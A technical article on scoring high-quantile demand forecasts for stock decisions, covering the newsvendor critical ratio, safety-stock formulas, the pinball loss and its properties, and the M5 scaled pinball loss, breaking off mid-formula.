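# Scaled pinball loss for high-quantile demand forecasts, and training forecast combinations on it for inventory decisions

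## Why stock decisions need a high quantile of demand

A demand forecast is usually one number, the sales a firm expects, which is rarely enough for deciding how much stock to hold. A firm that wants to run out only occasionally needs to know the level that demand will stay at or below with some high probability, say 95%. This level is the 95% quantile of demand, and 95% is its quantile level, written τ. The pinball loss scores quantile forecasts. The scaled pinball loss divides that score by a number specific to each product, which makes results for fast and slow sellers comparable.

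The reason for using a quantile comes from a much older problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing what customers will want. Francis Edgeworth worked on a version of it in 1888, for banks deciding how much cash to hold to cover random withdrawals. It is now called the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who buys a stack of papers each morning and has to throw away any that don't sell.

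*Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, describes a gift shop that orders a dated silver Christmas tree ornament in July. Each ornament costs $55 and sells for $80, and any left in January sell for half price, $40. The shop estimates that customers will want five (probability 20%), six (25%), seven (30%) or eight (25%).

Suppose the shop orders seven ornaments. Demand is seven or fewer with probability 75%, so seven is the 75% quantile. In the other 25% of cases demand exceeds stock, which is a stock-out. The cycle service level is the probability of getting through a replenishment cycle (here, the one Christmas season) without a stock-out, so for seven ornaments it is 75%. The fill rate is the share of units demanded that the shop can meet from stock. Expected demand is 6.6 ornaments and the expected shortage is a quarter of an ornament, so the fill rate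 for the same order is about 96%.

If the shop kept the ornament on the shelf all year, it would sell none in most weeks. Demand with many periods of zero sales is called intermittent demand, and it is common in retail. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the data from the VN2 inventory planning competition, which Szabłowski won. The data cover 599 store–product pairs, with zero sales in about 43% of the weekly records. The product was out of stock in 10.6% of the records, so roughly a quarter of the zeros reflect an empty shelf. Because sales can understate demand when a product is out of stock, a high quantile estimated directly from sales records will tend to be too low.

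### The critical ratio

In the notes, the shop should order one more ornament only if doing so raises its expected profit. An ornament earns $25 if it sells and loses $15 if it does not. The seventh sells if at least seven customers come, which has probability 55%, so its expected contribution is 0.55 × 25 − 0.45 × 15 = $7. The eighth sells with probability 25%, so its expected contribution is 0.25 × 25 − 0.75 × 15 = −$5, and the shop should order seven. Total expected profit is $149 for seven ornaments, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

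The general version needs two costs. Let *b* be the unit shortage cost, what the firm loses for each unit a customer wanted and could not have, and *h* the unit holding cost, what it loses on each unit left over. Let *F*(*Q*) be the probability that demand is at most *Q*. With *Q* units already ordered, the next unit avoids a shortage with probability 1 − *F*(*Q*) and stays on the shelf with probability *F*(*Q*). It is worth adding as long as

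$$b\,(1-F(Q)) \ge h\,F(Q).$$

Each extra unit is less likely to sell than the one before, so the left side falls as *Q* grows and the right side rises. Lecture slides from Seoul National University plot the two as curves that cross once. At the crossing,

$$F(Q) = \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, and the best order is the quantile of demand at that level. For the ornaments, the ratio is 25/40, or 62.5%. The shop can only order whole ornaments, so it orders the smallest quantity at which *F* reaches the ratio. *F* is 45% at six ornaments and 75% at seven, so the shop orders seven and gets a service level above the ratio. This is normal for products that sell in ones and twos.

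With a holding cost of 1, a shortage cost of 4 gives a critical ratio of 80%, 9 gives 90%, 19 gives 95% and 99 gives 99%. Only the proportion between the two costs matters. The VN2 competition charged 1.0 per unit of lost sales and 0.2 per unit left at the end of each week, which gives a critical ratio of about 83%. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026), the simulated firm stocks up to the quantile of the forecast distribution at the critical ratio.

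The derivation assumes a single period and costs proportional to the number of units. It gets more complicated when stock carries over for several periods or suppliers sell only full packs. Stock carries over in VN2, so 83% is an approximation there.

### The buffer above the mean

*Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of a baker who makes bagels for 10 cents each, sells them for $1.50, and gives the leftovers away. Forecast demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. If forecast errors are symmetric, baking 500 bagels meets all demand on only half of days. The critical ratio is the $1.40 profit per bagel divided by the $1.50 price, or about 93%, so the baker should bake the 93% quantile of demand, which is 618 bagels if demand is normally distributed.

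With 500 bagels, the baker loses about $48 a day on average, nearly all of it margin on bagels that customers wanted but could not buy. With 618, the average loss is about $15.50 a day. The mean forecast is the same in both cases and may be a good one, but the baker also needs to know the spread of demand around it.

For normal errors the buffer above the mean is a fixed number of standard deviations at each level. With a standard deviation of 100 units it grows like this:

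| Shortage cost (holding cost 1) | Quantile level | Buffer above the mean | Average units short per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 84 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 128 | 4.7 |
| 19 | 95% | 164 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 99% | 233 | 0.3 |

Raising stock from the 95% to the 99% quantile of demand takes about 69 more units and avoids, on average, 1.75 units of shortage per cycle. The extra stock adds roughly 66 in holding cost. Avoiding the shortages saves about 33 if each unit short costs 19, which doesn't cover the extra holding cost, and about 173 if each costs 99, which does.

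Much forecasting research has nevertheless aimed at the mean. *Inventory* (Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues, 2022), a review of the link between forecasting and stock control, found that forecasting research mostly deals with errors in point forecasts, while stock control may need quantiles or the whole distribution of demand over the lead time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores forecasts by inventory cost, but its simulator still uses a model's point forecast as the order. When shortages cost more than leftovers, such a test favours models that happen to forecast too high.

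### The safety-stock formula

Firms call the buffer safety stock, and most textbooks compute it in the way that Agbenyega and Quick (2025), in *Nonparametric Safety Stock Dimensioning*, set out:

$$\text{safety stock} = z_\tau\,\sigma\,\sqrt{L+R}.$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the standard normal quantile at the chosen level (about 1.65 for 95%), σ is the standard deviation of demand or of forecast errors in one period, *L* is the delivery lead time and *R* is the time between orders. The firm adds the result to its mean forecast over the same stretch of time. The assumptions that most often fail in practice are that errors are normally distributed and that σ is constant.

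Demand often has a long upper tail. Take an exponential distribution, a strongly skewed shape with many small values and a few very large ones, with mean and standard deviation both 100. The normal formula puts the 80% quantile at 184, and the true value is 161. At 99% the formula gives 333 and the true value is 461, so a shop that planned to run out in 1% of periods would run out in 3.6%. The sign of the error flips on the way up. A firm can therefore hold too much stock on products with a modest target and too little on the ones it most wants to protect, all from one formula. (Agbenyega and Quick, who work on server parts at Lenovo, add a plainer objection: nobody orders a negative or fractional number of processors.)

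It is harder to notice when the assumption of constant variance fails. A product's forecast errors might have a standard deviation of 50 units in ordinary weeks and 150 in promotion weeks, with equal numbers of each. The pooled standard deviation over the year is then about 112, and the 95% buffer is 184 units. That buffer is almost never too small in ordinary weeks, but it is too small in 11% of promotion weeks. The yearly stock-out rate is 5.5%, close to the 5% target, even though nearly all the stock-outs happen during promotions.

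Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018), in *Quantile forecast optimal combination to enhance safety stock estimation*, tested how common these failures are in forecast errors for 229 products of a British maker of household and personal care goods, each with 173 weeks of data. A standard test rejected normality for 86% of products at a lead time of one week and 70% at four weeks, since sums over longer periods look more normal. Another test found changing variance in 30% of products at one week and 99% at four. The 99% may be too high. The paper's variance models use overlapping four-week totals, and neighbouring totals share three of their four weeks. If the test used the same totals, it would find clusters of large errors even where the variance never changed. The 30% at one week does not have this problem.

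Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, studied a consumer-goods company that uses the textbook formula. They found widespread departures from normality and forecasts that were systematically too high. In an earlier paper, *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), they compared forecast errors from different years, product by product, and rejected the hypothesis of an unchanged distribution in 44% of comparisons. For most products, the errors had narrowed or moved closer to zero over time, so a σ estimated from old errors would give too much stock.

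Safety stock has a simple definition that does not assume a normal distribution. Trapero and colleagues define it as the quantile of the forecast error at the target service level, however one estimates that quantile.

### The protection interval

The square root in the formula accounts for the protection interval, which is the time a stock decision has to last until the next one can take effect. In VN2, a shop orders at the end of each week and the goods arrive two weeks later, in time for sale at the start of the third week. Next week's order arrives one week after that. So today's order, together with stock on the shelf and on the way, must cover three weeks of demand, two for the lead time and one between orders. Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, give the general rule as lead time plus review period. A firm that can reorder at any moment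 has no review period, so its protection interval is the lead time alone.

The forecast must be a quantile of total demand over that interval, which is not the sum of the daily quantiles. If daily demand is normal and independent from day to day, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, the 95% quantile for one day is 16.6 units, and seven of these sum to about 116. Weekly demand has mean 70 and standard deviation 4 × √7, or 10.6, so its 95% quantile is about 87. A shop that stocked 116 units would run out in roughly one week out of 150,000.

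The sum of the seven daily quantiles is too high for the week because it is the demand of a week in which all seven days are high, which is rare when the days are independent. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) states that quantiles add up at every level if and only if the parts always rise and fall together.

For slow sellers, summing daily quantiles can instead give too low a weekly figure. If a product sells one unit on 3% of days and none on the rest, its daily 95% quantile is zero, and so is the sum over seven days. Yet the chance of at least one sale in a week is 19%, and the weekly 95% quantile is one unit. A planner who summed the daily forecasts would never stock the product.

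One way to get a quantile of total demand over several days is to forecast the total directly. Another is to simulate many runs of daily demand, add up each run, and take the quantile of the totals. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends summing simulated paths because they keep the dependence between days. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) studies a factory with a seven-day lead time and gets its quantiles by simulating sums of seven draws from the daily distribution. Independent draws leave out any tendency of busy days to follow busy days.

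That omission matters, and so does a subtler one. The √7 is right only if forecast errors on different days are unrelated. At the company that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied for their safety-stock method, about half of 153 products had strong positive correlation between one week's error and the next. And errors are correlated even when demand itself is not, as Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, proved. The forecaster does not know the true mean and has to estimate it. If the estimate is one unit too low, it is one unit too low on every day of the interval, and the misses pile up instead of cancelling. For *L* periods of independent demand with variance σ², the variance of the total error is

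$$L\sigma^2 + L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}),$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated mean. In the example above, a shop that estimates the mean from the last 28 days needs a buffer of 19.5 units and not 17.4. For shorter histories and longer lead times the gap is wider, and Prak and colleagues found that usual methods could leave safety stock up to 30% too low. Saoud and colleagues recommend skipping the scaling altogether and measuring the spread of past errors over the full interval, which in their simulations came closer to the target service level than the alternatives.

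### Cycle service level and fill rate

The quantile level controls how often stock runs out, but has much less to do with how many units are missing when it does. In *Inventory Optimization*, Vandeput (2020) gives the example of a weekly order, where a 95% cycle service level means having enough stock in 19 weeks out of 20 but does not specify how large the shortage is in the twentieth.

Two products restocked to 100 units every week can have the same cycle service level but very different fill rates. For example, customers want 100 units of the first in nineteen weeks and 105 in the twentieth. They want 10 units of the second in nineteen weeks, and then one bulk order arrives for 300. Both products have a cycle service level of 95%. The first is 5 units short out of 2,005, a fill rate of 99.8%, and the second is 200 short out of 490, a fill rate of 59%. The gap can be even larger when demand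 is intermittent. A product that nobody wants in nine weeks out of ten has a cycle service level of 90% and a fill rate of zero if it is never stocked.

The quantile a firm needs also depends on its order size. MIT's *Note on Inventory Service Levels* gives the fill rate for a firm that reorders whenever stock falls to a set point as one minus the expected shortage per order divided by the order quantity. With a safety factor of 1.64 (a 95% level), a standard deviation of demand over the lead time of 50 units and orders of 100 units, the expected shortage is about one unit and the fill rate is 99%. With orders of 500, the same shortage is spread over five times as much demand. A firm with a 99% fill-rate target therefore needs roughly the 95% quantile if it orders 100 units at a time, but only about the 82% quantile if it orders 500.

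Customers of the consumer-goods company above judged it by fill rate, but its formula targeted cycle service level. When Fernández-Palacios and colleagues simulated a method built around the fill rate, average inventory fell by 9.9% with no statistically significant loss of fill rate, though slightly more weeks had a stock-out. The definition of "fill rate" varies between sources, which matters when comparing such results. In the MIT ornament notes, for example, it means the probability of meeting all demand, which is the cycle service level.

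### Choosing the level without knowing the shortage cost

Calculating the critical ratio requires a shortage cost, which few firms know. Holding costs such as warehousing, insurance and depreciation are mostly on the books, but the cost of a shortage depends on what the customer does next. *Choice under uncertainty* describes possibilities ranging from buying a substitute with a better margin to leaving for a competitor and complaining in public. It cites a study of a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a stock-out, lost cross-sales and lost later orders, were almost twice the revenue lost on the item itself. A firm that counted only the lost sale would choose too low a quantile.

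Trapero and colleagues note that firms in supply chains often set a target service level because the cost of a shortage is hard to estimate. They test targets of 85%, 90%, 95% and 99% without assigning costs to any product. Each target still implies a cost ratio. A 90% target minimises expected cost only if a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one, and a 95% target only if it costs nineteen times as much. The textbook chapter warns of managers who find the choice of level daunting and ask for 99.99%, which minimises expected cost only if one lost sale costs as much as 9,999 unsold units.

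## Scoring a quantile forecast with the pinball loss

Suppose a firm has settled on the 95% level and has two forecasts of next week's quantile, 160 and 200 units. Demand turns out to be 130. Neither forecast was wrong in the ordinary sense, since each only gave a level that demand should stay under in 19 weeks out of 20. Scoring them by their distance from 130 would reward forecasts near the middle of demand, and the firm wanted something else. The pinball loss deals with this by using a different rate for each side. For a forecast *q* of the quantile at level τ and an observed demand *y*, it is

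$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

Lower is better. At τ = 0.95, every unit of demand above the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss and every unit of forecast above demand adds 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Here are three constant forecasts over three weeks, in which demand was 90, 130 and 180:

| Forecast | Demand 90 | Demand 130 | Demand 180 | Average loss |
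|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 16.5 |
| 160 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 8.0 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The week with demand of 180 determines the ranking. The 95% quantile of three numbers is the largest one, so the best constant forecast for these three weeks is 180, with an average loss of 2.3.

### Names and origin

The pinball loss has several other names. It is called the quantile loss or quantile score in *Quantile Loss (Quantile Score)*, a documentation page for scores, a Python package of forecast scores. In finance, where a quantile of possible losses is called the value-at-risk, the usual name is tick loss, as in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025). Statisticians sometimes call it an "asymmetric piecewise linear scoring function", and in operations research it is the newsvendor loss.

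Some authors also multiply the loss by two, so that it equals the absolute error at the 50% level. Bosse (2025), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, does this, as does *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021). The factor doesn't change any ranking, but a reader comparing average losses from two papers needs to know whether both use it.

Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces the idea of finding a quantile by minimising a lopsided linear loss back to Edgeworth's 1888 paper on banking. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, turned it into a general method of estimation. To find the 95% quantile of a single list of past demands, one can sort the list and count 95% of the way up. Sorting stops working once the quantile should depend on price, season and promotions, because hardly any two weeks share the same values. Bassett and Koenker instead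 chose the coefficients of a linear formula to minimise the total pinball loss over the data.

If the formula includes a constant term, the fraction of observations below the fitted line is close to τ. Koenker gives the condition as *N*/*n* ≤ τ ≤ (*N* + *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, *p* the number of coefficients and *N* the number of observations strictly below the line. With 200 weeks, three coefficients and τ = 0.95, between 187 and 190 weeks lie below the line. The condition assumes that at most *p* observations fall exactly on the line. Sales records with many zeros can easily violate this assumption.

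### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Let *F*(*q*) again be the probability that demand is at most *q*, and raise the forecast by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − *F*(*q*), demand is above the forecast and the loss falls at the rate τ. With probability *F*(*q*), demand is at or below it and the loss rises at the rate 1 − τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q)-\tau\,(1-F(q)) = F(q)-\tau.$$

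Since *F* never decreases, the slope is negative while *F*(*q*) is below τ and positive once *F*(*q*) is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until the forecast reaches the quantile at level τ and rises afterwards, so that quantile minimizes it. The proof requires only that demand have a finite mean; it need not be normal or symmetric. Koenker gets the same result by differentiating two integrals.

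When demand comes in whole numbers, *F* rises in jumps and may pass τ without equalling it. The slope then changes sign at the smallest quantity where *F* is at least τ, so the expected loss is lowest there. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the inventory version of this argument, which leads to the rule the gift shop used for its ornaments.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a score consistent for a quantile if a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting that quantile. To show what happens when the score isn't consistent for the quantity reported, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean each day. Another forecast 0.05 every day. The second had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises expected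 absolute error and the first had reported the mean. Likewise, if a product sells nothing in most weeks, its median demand is zero, and no constant forecast has a lower mean absolute error than a forecast of zero.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Adding up the slope between the true quantile *q*\* and the forecast *q* gives the expected loss in excess of the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_\tau(q,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,L_\tau(q^*,Y)=\int_{q^*}^{q}\bigl(F(x)-\tau\bigr)\,dx.$$

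Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, build their analysis on this integral. It is positive on both sides of *q*\*, since for a forecast that is too low both the integrand and the direction of integration change sign. Above the quantile, *F* can rise no higher than 1, so the slope at τ = 0.95 never exceeds 0.05. Below it, the slope can go as far as −0.95. Take normal demand with a standard deviation of 100 units, for which the smallest expected loss at the 95% level is 10.3:

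| Size of the miss (units) | Extra expected loss, forecast too low | Extra expected loss, forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 48.1 | 7.9 |

The penalty is much less lopsided than 19 to 1, at least for moderate misses. A forecast that is 100 units too low does no harm at all in the many weeks when demand stays below it, so the high rate only applies now and then. For small misses the two sides are nearly equal, and the extra loss is close to

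$$\tfrac12\,f(q^*)\,(q-q^*)^2,$$

where *f* is the density of demand, meaning how much probability there is per unit of demand around that point. A miss of 10 units raises the expected loss by only half a percent.

The curve is nearly flat wherever *f* is small. For normal demand, the density at the 99% quantile is about a fifteenth of the density at the median, so the same small miss adds about a fifteenth as much to the expected loss. The curve can also be completely flat. Suppose a firm is forecasting the 95% quantile for a product that sells between 80 and 120 units in 95% of weeks and between 280 and 320 in the other 5%, when it is on promotion. *F* is exactly 95% everywhere from 120 to 280, so the slope is zero and every forecast in that range has the same expected loss. The firm could not use the score to choose between stocking 120 units and stocking 280, however much data it had.

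A low density also makes the quantile harder to locate, since few past weeks fall near it. Chen and Ma study the simplest method, which takes the quantile of past demand. When the distribution has enough probability close to the quantile, the extra loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of observations *n* grows. Without that condition, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√*n*. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

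We can also use the integral to calculate how much the errors of the safety-stock formula from the previous section increase the expected loss. For exponential demand with mean 100, the normal formula gave 184 where the true 80% quantile is 161, and 333 where the true 99% quantile is 461. The first error raises the expected loss by 0.5, or 1.6%, above its minimum of 32.2. The second raises it by 1.3, or about 29%, above its minimum of 4.6.

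### The loss as a stock cost

Let a firm stock *q* units for a single period, with the same unit shortage cost *b* and unit holding cost *h* as before. Dividing both costs by *b* + *h* turns them into τ and 1 − τ, where τ is the critical ratio, so

$$b\,\max(y-q,0)+h\,\max(q-y,0)=(b+h)\,L_\tau(q,y),\qquad \tau=\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

Multiplying both costs by the same number only changes the units (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026, *What is the Value of Censored Data?*). The identity holds in every period as well as on average. If one forecast has a lower average loss than another at the critical ratio, stocking to it would have cost less over the same periods.

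For the gift shop's ornaments, a missed sale costs $25 and a leftover costs $15, so *b* + *h* is $40 and the quantile level is 25/40, or 62.5%.

| Ornaments ordered | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost | Expected pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $23 | 0.575 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.65 | $16 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.40 | $21 | 0.525 |

Each cost is 40 times the loss beside it. With perfect foresight the shop would earn $165 on average, and subtracting the costs gives back the expected profits of $142, $149 and $144. The slope formula also holds between seven and eight ornaments, where *F* is 75%. The slope is 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125, and the loss rises by 0.125.

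Scoring at the wrong quantile level can lead a shop to order the wrong quantity. At τ = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.27 for seven ornaments and 0.07 for eight, so a shop that scored its options at 95% out of habit would order eight and earn $5 less.

The pinball loss is also a sum over individual units. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) breaks the loss into thresholds, and for stock each threshold corresponds to one unit. A unit that the firm stocked and nobody wanted adds 1 − τ, a unit that somebody wanted and the firm did not stock adds τ, and all other units add nothing.

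This view helps explain when to use the pinball loss, which is only one of many consistent scores for a quantile. Gneiting summarises the result that, under mild conditions, replacing *q* and *y* in the formula with *g*(*q*) and *g*(*y*) gives a consistent score for any function *g* that never decreases, and that every consistent score has this form. If *g* is the logarithm, the score depends on the ratio of forecast to demand. Ehm and colleagues show that the choice of *g* determines how much weight each threshold gets, and that changing the weights can change the ranking of imperfect forecasts. The plain pinball loss weights every unit equally, which is right when the hundredth unit costs as much to hold, or to miss, as the tenth.

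The identity is about demand, but a firm's records usually contain sales. Suppose customers wanted 180 units in a week when the shelf held 120, so the firm recorded 120. A forecast of 130 then gets a loss of 0.5 for being 10 units too high, when it should get 47.5 for being 50 too low. A firm that scores against such records will tend to prefer low forecasts, and more data of the same kind may not help. Kumar and Mouchtaki show that if past stock never rose above some ceiling, distributions that differ only above the ceiling produce the same records. A few weeks with deliberately high stock help a lot. In their calculation with 50 observations, replacing one record cut off by a stockout with a fully observed one reduced the worst-case extra cost of a standard correction method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, by about 23.5%. Replacing five reduced it by about 61%.

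### The smallest reachable loss

Even a perfect quantile forecast has a positive expected loss, because demand still varies around it. For normal demand there is a short formula. Write the forecast as the mean plus *k* standard deviations, with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function. The expected shortage is σ[φ(*k*) − *k*(1 − Φ(*k*))] and the expected leftover is σ[φ(*k*) + *k*Φ(*k*)]. Multiplying the first by τ and the second by 1 − τ and adding them gives

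$$\mathbb{E}\,L_\tau=\sigma\bigl[\varphi(k)+k\,(\Phi(k)-\tau)\bigr].$$

At the true quantile Φ(*k*) equals τ, the second term vanishes, and the smallest reachable loss is σφ(*z*<sub>τ</sub>), where *z*<sub>τ</sub> is the standard normal quantile. With σ = 100 and a holding cost of 1:

| Quantile level | Shortage cost | Smallest expected loss | Smallest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 39.9 | 80 |
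| 80% | 4 | 28.0 | 140 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.5 | 175 |
| 95% | 19 | 10.3 | 206 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.7 | 267 |

As the level rises, the loss falls but the cost rises, because the loss leaves out the factor *b* + *h*, which grows from 2 to 100 down the table. A lower loss at a high quantile therefore does not mean that the quantile is easier to forecast, and losses at different levels are not comparable. An average loss of 12 is 16% above the best possible at the 95% level and four and a half times the best possible at 99%. At 80%, no forecast could achieve an average loss that low in the long run.

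The formula also gives the extra cost of stocking at the wrong level. At τ = 0.95, the 99% quantile has an expected loss of 12.0, which is 1.66 above the minimum before rounding. Multiplying this difference by 20 gives the net cost of about 33 found earlier for a unit shortage cost of 19.

### Adding up the loss over all levels

Some firms need more than one quantile, and some forecasting methods produce a whole distribution. The usual score for a distribution turns out to be the pinball loss added up over every level. To see this, take one threshold *x* and let *F*(*x*) now be the forecast probability that demand is at most *x*. If demand does turn out to be at most *x*, the unit at *x* adds 1 − τ at every level whose quantile lies above *x*, and those are the levels above *F*(*x*). Over all such levels this comes to ½(1 − *F*(*x*))². If demand exceeds *x*, the unit adds τ at every level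 below *F*(*x*), which comes to ½*F*(*x*)². In both cases the result is half the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Adding over all thresholds gives

$$2\int_0^1 L_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx.$$

The right-hand side is the continuous ranked probability score. Bosse, citing Gneiting and Raftery (2007), describes it as a generalisation of the absolute error to whole distributions. For counts, the integral becomes a sum over whole numbers, and the score is called the discrete ranked probability score. Forecasters often have only a few quantiles, so Bosse's package averages the pinball losses at those levels into a weighted interval score, which approaches the continuous score as more evenly spaced levels are added.

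This total is a crude measure for a firm that cares about the 95% quantile. When demand is normal and the forecast is exactly right, the levels above 95% contribute only 1% of the expected score, and the levels above 80% contribute 12%. A forecast with twice the necessary loss at every level above 95% would see its total rise by only 1%, which noise could easily hide.

*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (Wang, Kang and Petropoulos, 2023) describes a disagreement about whether to score the whole distribution or only certain quantiles. Boylan and Syntetos argued in 2006 that accuracy over the whole distribution can mislead and that upper quantiles suit inventory work better, while Kolassa argued in 2016 that a single quantile may not be enough. Kolassa's concern applies when one forecast serves several decisions or the firm does not yet know which quantile it needs.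 But once the critical ratio is known and the decision covers a single period, the pinball loss at that level is the cost, and the rest of the distribution does not affect it.

### Checking the sides

It is easy to write the formula with τ and 1 − τ on the wrong sides. Wang and colleagues use LightGBM, a widely used machine-learning method based on decision trees, to forecast quantiles. In the notation used above, the loss they print for it is

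$$\begin{cases}(1-\tau)\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ \tau\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

Here τ multiplies the excess of the forecast over demand. The same slope argument now gives a slope of *F*(*q*) − (1 − τ), so the minimum is at the 1 − τ quantile. A model trained on this formula at τ = 0.95 would learn the level that demand exceeds 95% of the time, which is zero for a slow-selling product.

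This is probably a mistake only in the write-up, because the paper's inventory cost has the two sides the right way round, with shortages costing 4, 9 or 19 times as much as leftovers for the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. The results can't confirm this, because Wang and colleagues forecast all the levels from 1% to 99% and then build a distribution by counting how often each value occurs among them. A consistent reversal would swap the 5% forecast with the 95% forecast but leave the counts almost unchanged. A firm that used only the 95% forecast from such a model would get the 5% forecast instead.

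Koenker's survey has a similar slip. One sentence places about τ*n* of the observations above the fitted line, but the condition a few lines later correctly places them below it.

One line of code catches the error:

```
assert loss(forecast=0, demand=1, tau=0.95) > loss(forecast=1, demand=0, tau=0.95)
```

With the correct formula the two values are 0.95 and 0.05, or 1.9 and 0.1 if the software includes the factor of two. The test has to use a level well away from 50%, because at 50% the two sides are equal and a reversal makes no difference. Library functions are worth testing too, because swapping the forecast and the demand has the same effect as swapping τ and 1 − τ. The scikit-learn function *mean_pinball_loss* takes the observed value first, while the example code for scores starts with the forecast.

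To test a whole training pipeline, a firm can fit a constant forecast at τ = 0.95 to the whole numbers from 1 to 99. The fitted value should be 95, and a reversed loss gives 5.

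## Scaling the loss to compare and pool products

Suppose a shop sells detergent and a stain-remover pen. Weekly demand for both is normal, with a standard deviation of 300 units for the detergent and 3 for the pen. At the 95% level, the smallest expected loss is 30.9 for the detergent and 0.31 for the pen. The shop tries two forecasting methods:

| | Detergent | Pen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
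| Method A, loss | 32.0 | 0.60 | 16.3 |
| Method B, loss | 33.0 | 0.32 | 16.7 |
| Method A, scaled loss | 0.094 | 0.176 | 0.135 |
| Method B, scaled loss | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Method A has the lower average loss, although its loss on the pen is nearly twice what it needs to be. The pen hardly affects the average because its losses are a hundredth the size of the detergent's. The bottom two rows show each loss divided by the product's mean absolute week-to-week change in demand, which is about 340 units for the detergent and 3.4 for the pen. After scaling, method B has the lower average loss.

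### The M5 score

The best-known version of the scaled pinball loss comes from the M5 competition of 2020, which used daily sales from Walmart. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, describe the half of the contest that asked for quantiles. Teams forecast nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series, and HKUST's *M5 Forecasting* (2024), a set of course slides, gives the scoring rule. For one series and one quantile level it is

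$$\mathrm{SPL}(\tau)=\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}L_\tau(q_t,y_t)}{\frac1{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|},$$

where *n* is the number of days in the training data and *h* is the 28 days that teams had to forecast. The numerator is the average pinball loss, and the denominator is the scale. A score of 0.1 means that the average loss was a tenth of the product's usual day-to-day change in sales.

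*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed scaling errors this way because many existing accuracy measures can be infinite or undefined. A percentage error, for instance, is undefined on a day with no sales. Dividing by the mean absolute change avoids this problem as long as sales changed at least once.

The scale is calculated from a product's first non-zero sale onward. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, which covers the point-forecast half of the contest, that many of the products went on sale after the data began. A product launched on day 1,500 of 1,941 has about 441 days of sales, and counting the earlier zeros would make its scale 4.4 times smaller and its score 4.4 times larger.

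The nine quantile levels are 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%. They come from the median and four prediction intervals, so they do not include 90%, 95% or 99%. The competition averaged the nine scores for each series, then averaged across series, weighting each series by its dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data.

Of the 42,840 series in M5, 30,490 are combinations of product and store. The other 12,350 are totals by product, department, category, store and state, up to a single series for all sales. The twelve aggregation levels cover the same total dollar sales, so each has one twelfth of the weight. The nine levels that add up many products contain only 154 series but carry three quarters of the weight. The product–store series, which a store would use to reorder, carry one twelfth. A team could therefore do well in M5 without being especially good at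 forecasting individual products at individual stores.

### What a scale changes and what it leaves alone

For a single product with a fixed scale, dividing the loss by the scale does not change the ranking of forecasts, because every forecast's loss is divided by the same number. If the shop combines several forecasts of that product, the weights that minimise the loss also minimise the scaled loss.

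Scaling can change which forecast ranks better for a product if the scale changes over time. Suppose the scale is 10 in one test period and 50 in the next. Forecast A has losses of 10 and 20 in the two periods, and forecast B has losses of 14 and 12. B has the lower average loss, 13 against 15, but A has the lower average scaled loss, 0.70 against 0.82. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) recomputes the scale for each forecast from the preceding 8,192 hours. Since that is nearly a year of data and the window moves one day at a time, its scales should change slowly.

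Between products, the scale always matters. Averaging scaled losses means minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}\,L_i,$$

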